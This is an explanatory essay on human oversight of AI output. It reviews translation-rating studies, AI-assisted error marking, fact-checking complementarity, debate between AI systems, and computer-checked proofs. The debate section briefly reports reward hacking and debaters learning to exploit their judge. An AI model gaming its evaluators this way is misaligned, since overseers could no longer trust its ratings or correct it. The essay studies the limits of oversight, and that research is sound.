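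The last row guards against testing an AI on task descriptions written by someone who already knew the answer. If someone writes a programming task after seeing the solution, the description may name the faulty file or use the same terms as the fix. Medical exam questions usually leave out the irrelevant complaints and half-remembered dates that a real patient would include. An AI may do well on these tidy versions and worse on the original problems.

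Outside translation, rating fluency is less likely to favor human work, because language models write polished prose easily and good formatting already helps them in comparisons of office work. But readability also affects whether anyone can check the work. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment relied on their own tests partly because they couldn't follow the trained model's code, so scoring readability separately might have revealed a problem they missed when judging correctness.

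Even a doctor in the right specialty may need more than the AI's answer to judge its medical advice. A cardiologist can recognize a dangerous dose, but can't tell whether advice to wait a week was sound without knowing what the patient left out. Some errors will show up only when the patient returns.

### Whether anyone can judge the work

The five recommendations are most useful when better judges exist and someone will pay them. The translation evidence applies directly to these cases. A developer who can't afford professionals for every rating could have them re-rate a random sample, measure which errors the cheaper raters miss, and correct the training data or change the instructions. The sample should include answers the cheaper raters liked, because the errors they didn't notice will be in those answers.

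Experts can sometimes recognize errors in work they could not have produced. A mathematician may find a gap in a proof they could not have devised, and an engineer may notice a security flaw in a program that would have taken a year to write. The translation studies show that experts catch more when they have time, context and a good procedure, but this evidence is only partly relevant here because the professionals who judged the translations could also have written them. That experience probably helped them notice what was missing.

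In other cases, no person can judge the work unaided, because it is too long or depends on ideas that nobody yet understands. The translation studies offer little guidance here, because they revealed crowd workers' weaknesses by comparing them with professionals. When no better judge exists, a blind spot that all the evaluators share may go undiscovered.

Researchers can study this problem with questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. They give non-experts help from an AI, then compare their answers with the experts' answers. The non-experts stand in for humanity facing an AI that knows more than anyone. The test is imperfect, because the experts may be wrong and the AI in most such tests isn't trying to hide anything. But it lets researchers measure whether a method of oversight works before people have to depend on it.

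### Marking errors with AI help

Asking capable judges to mark errors before giving a score is a simple way to get better evaluations from them. In *Error Span Annotation*, raters who did this agreed with one another, and with their own earlier ratings, more than raters using the slower MQM method. The next step is to let an AI propose the errors.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators rate English-to-German translations in which GPT-4 had already highlighted possible mistakes. The translators could delete marks, add new ones or change their severity. Their final annotations had 1.63 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.45 without GPT-4's highlights, and their average score for the translations was 76.7 instead of 81.8. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds.

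That saving is less impressive than it sounds, because the time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Most of the extra marks came from GPT-4, which had highlighted 1.51 errors per segment on its own. The translators also agreed more with one another, but that is to be expected when they start from the same list of errors.

The team damaged some translations in places the AI had not highlighted, to test whether the translators still read for themselves. Translators marked the damage 71 percent of the time with AI help and 56 percent without it. But they scored the damaged version lower than the intact one in only 76 percent of cases with help, compared with 86 percent without. They were also slightly less willing to accept the AI's marks right after seeing that it had missed obvious damage, so they hadn't stopped paying attention.

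The test used gibberish, which is much easier to notice than a subtle mistranslation. Zouhar and colleagues also found that skipping segments in which the AI found no errors could save up to 24 percent of the budget, with almost no effect on the ranking of systems. This is sensible for choosing a translation system but riskier for oversight, because people would never read the segments whose errors the AI can't detect.

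### Relying on an assistant that is usually right

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help on a task closer to everyday oversight. Online workers checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually correct. An AI fact-checker working alone got 87.7 percent right, compared with 75.1 percent for the average worker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several workers was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

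The researchers then tried nine ways of helping workers with the difficult sentences. The best was to show them the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, workers' accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent, and when it was wrong, their accuracy didn't fall. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85 percent accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of workers who saw only the evidence produced the best overall result, 91.3 percent.

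By a later round, the workers had had more practice, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A company that tests its review process only once could end up with an assistant that makes its reviewers less accurate.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains on a wider range of questions, including science, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9 percent of the time, and sending some questions to people raised accuracy only to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 percent of questions, so even always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy only to about 78 percent. The AI's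 confidence was little help in identifying those 8.9 percent of questions.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for the AI alone. People improved mostly by adopting the AI's correct suggestions, and they did not get significantly better at answering when the AI was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with several kinds of question but not at all with detecting deception, which is one of the most important tasks for oversight.

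People who accept an AI's suggestions aren't necessarily careless. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help judges when an AI is right most of the time but not always. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of its mistakes corrects 30 answers. But if the reviewer also overrules 5 percent of the correct answers, that adds about 48 mistakes, and accuracy falls from 95 to 93 percent. Accepting every answer would have kept accuracy at 95 percent but left all 50 of the assistant's mistakes uncorrected.

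Reviewers can sometimes improve on the work of an AI that is more accurate than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test on court cases in which the defendant has not responded. Reviewers checked whether each case met a list of legal requirements, and on their own they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. When they saw the AI's recommendations, they sometimes followed wrong ones but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they did better than the AI alone on most requirements. A checklist may make mistakes easier to find than a single question about whether a long answer is correct.

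As with other forms of help, giving people an AI's written critiques doesn't guarantee that they will add anything to the AI's own review. Jain and colleagues say that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out flaws in AI output, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### Debate

A judge who can't evaluate an answer directly may find it easier to evaluate an argument about it. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. The AI defending the true answer may be able to expose its opponent's false claims, even if the judge would never have found them alone.

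In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short rounds. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

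| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate significantly improved people's answers, while a single adviser did not. But a judge who is right in 57.6 percent of cases is still far from reliable, since guessing would have been right half the time. The gain came partly from correcting false beliefs that the researchers had deliberately included. The weighted vote did better, which suggests that overseers should use several judges.

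The last two rows of the table show mixed results for AI judges, although Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite statistically significant. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority changed its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Discussion can therefore spread errors as well as correct them.

Other tests of debate have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. AI judges imitating particular people were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves. But in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking test, a one-round debate was no better than no help at all. One possible reason, from Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, is that debate has helped most consistently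 when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. They also cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

That condition will often hold for very capable systems, but an oversight method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the AI may fail when the gap is large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight became stronger.

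Debate could also replace the ordinary ratings used in training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than training on an AI judge's ratings. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. In another recent experiment they review, training with debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Training on flawed ratings remains a danger if bad arguments can persuade the judge.

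### Proofs that a computer can check

Computers can check some work, so evaluating it doesn't depend on a person's taste or resistance to persuasion. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and would take a person about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

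The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and its definitions have been through expert review. The communities based their verdict on four checks:

- Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
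- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the checkers the communities use come with proofs, based on standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Nobody had to judge whether Claude's argument sounded convincing, and persuasive writing would not have made an invalid step pass.

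When the software Lean checks a proof, people no longer have to judge the proof, but they still have to judge whether it proves the intended statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. A short piece of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only someone who knows the intended theorem will see the mistake. No proof of this false statement could pass, but a statement that is accidentally too weak might be easy to prove.

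Checking the statement can itself be difficult. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a short statement of it that experts had examined.

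A computer-checked proof may also cover less than readers assume. The Xena blog found that about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who saw it alongside the paper could easily think so. Running the check may also require outside help. The blog's author couldn't compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company provided access to a much more powerful computer.

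Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding why. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results verified in Lean but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" until one has studied the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect further work to explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof, and mathematicians will need that explanation to use those ideas elsewhere.

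Most work that people need to oversee has no such statement to prove. A programmer can sometimes prove that code meets a specification, but the specification may omit something the user needs. Nobody can formally specify what makes a medical answer good advice for a frightened patient. Overseers can still look for parts of a task that a computer can check, such as a calculation in a research report, and save experts' time for the rest.

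### Weak raters and impossible standards

Much of the evidence supports the view that parity claims have overstated what AI can do. Microsoft's translation system no longer tied with human translators when professionals read whole articles, and WMT's hurried raters missed most of the errors that careful translators found. If developers train AI on similar ratings, they may reward the errors that raters overlook. On this reading, a parity claim should count for little until the best available judges have tried to refute it.

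Critics can always ask for a stricter test. After an AI satisfies crowd workers, they can demand that professionals judge its work, then senior professionals, then professionals with unlimited time. Some of these demands are reasonable, since a stricter test can reveal real errors. But together they can let critics avoid ever conceding, especially if critics propose each test only after the AI has passed the previous one.

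It helps to apply the same test to human work. The professionals in Läubli and colleagues' study judged Microsoft's human translation more accurate than its system's output, but they favored it over a second human translation by an even wider margin. If this evidence rules out human parity in accuracy for the machine, it also rules it out for the second human translator. "Human level" therefore can't mean matching every competent human, even though the machine was judged less accurate than the better translator.

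Critics could also say in advance which judges, human work and result would change their minds. The five recommendations meet this standard fairly well. WMT has adopted some of them, and machines still scored above the human reference in many language pairs in 2025. The raters often weren't professional translators, so critics can fairly ask for a repeat with professionals, but they should then accept the outcome.

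AI would still need oversight even if evaluators accepted that it matches human work. A system that makes fewer mistakes than a professional may make different and more dangerous ones, or repeat the same mistake for millions of users. Strict raters are useful for finding these mistakes even if the system is better on average. But refusing to accept that AI matches human work can leave decisions with people who make them less well. In Jain and colleagues' first round of fact-checking, a majority vote of unaided workers on every sentence would have been 80.6 percent accurate, about 7 points below the AI alone.
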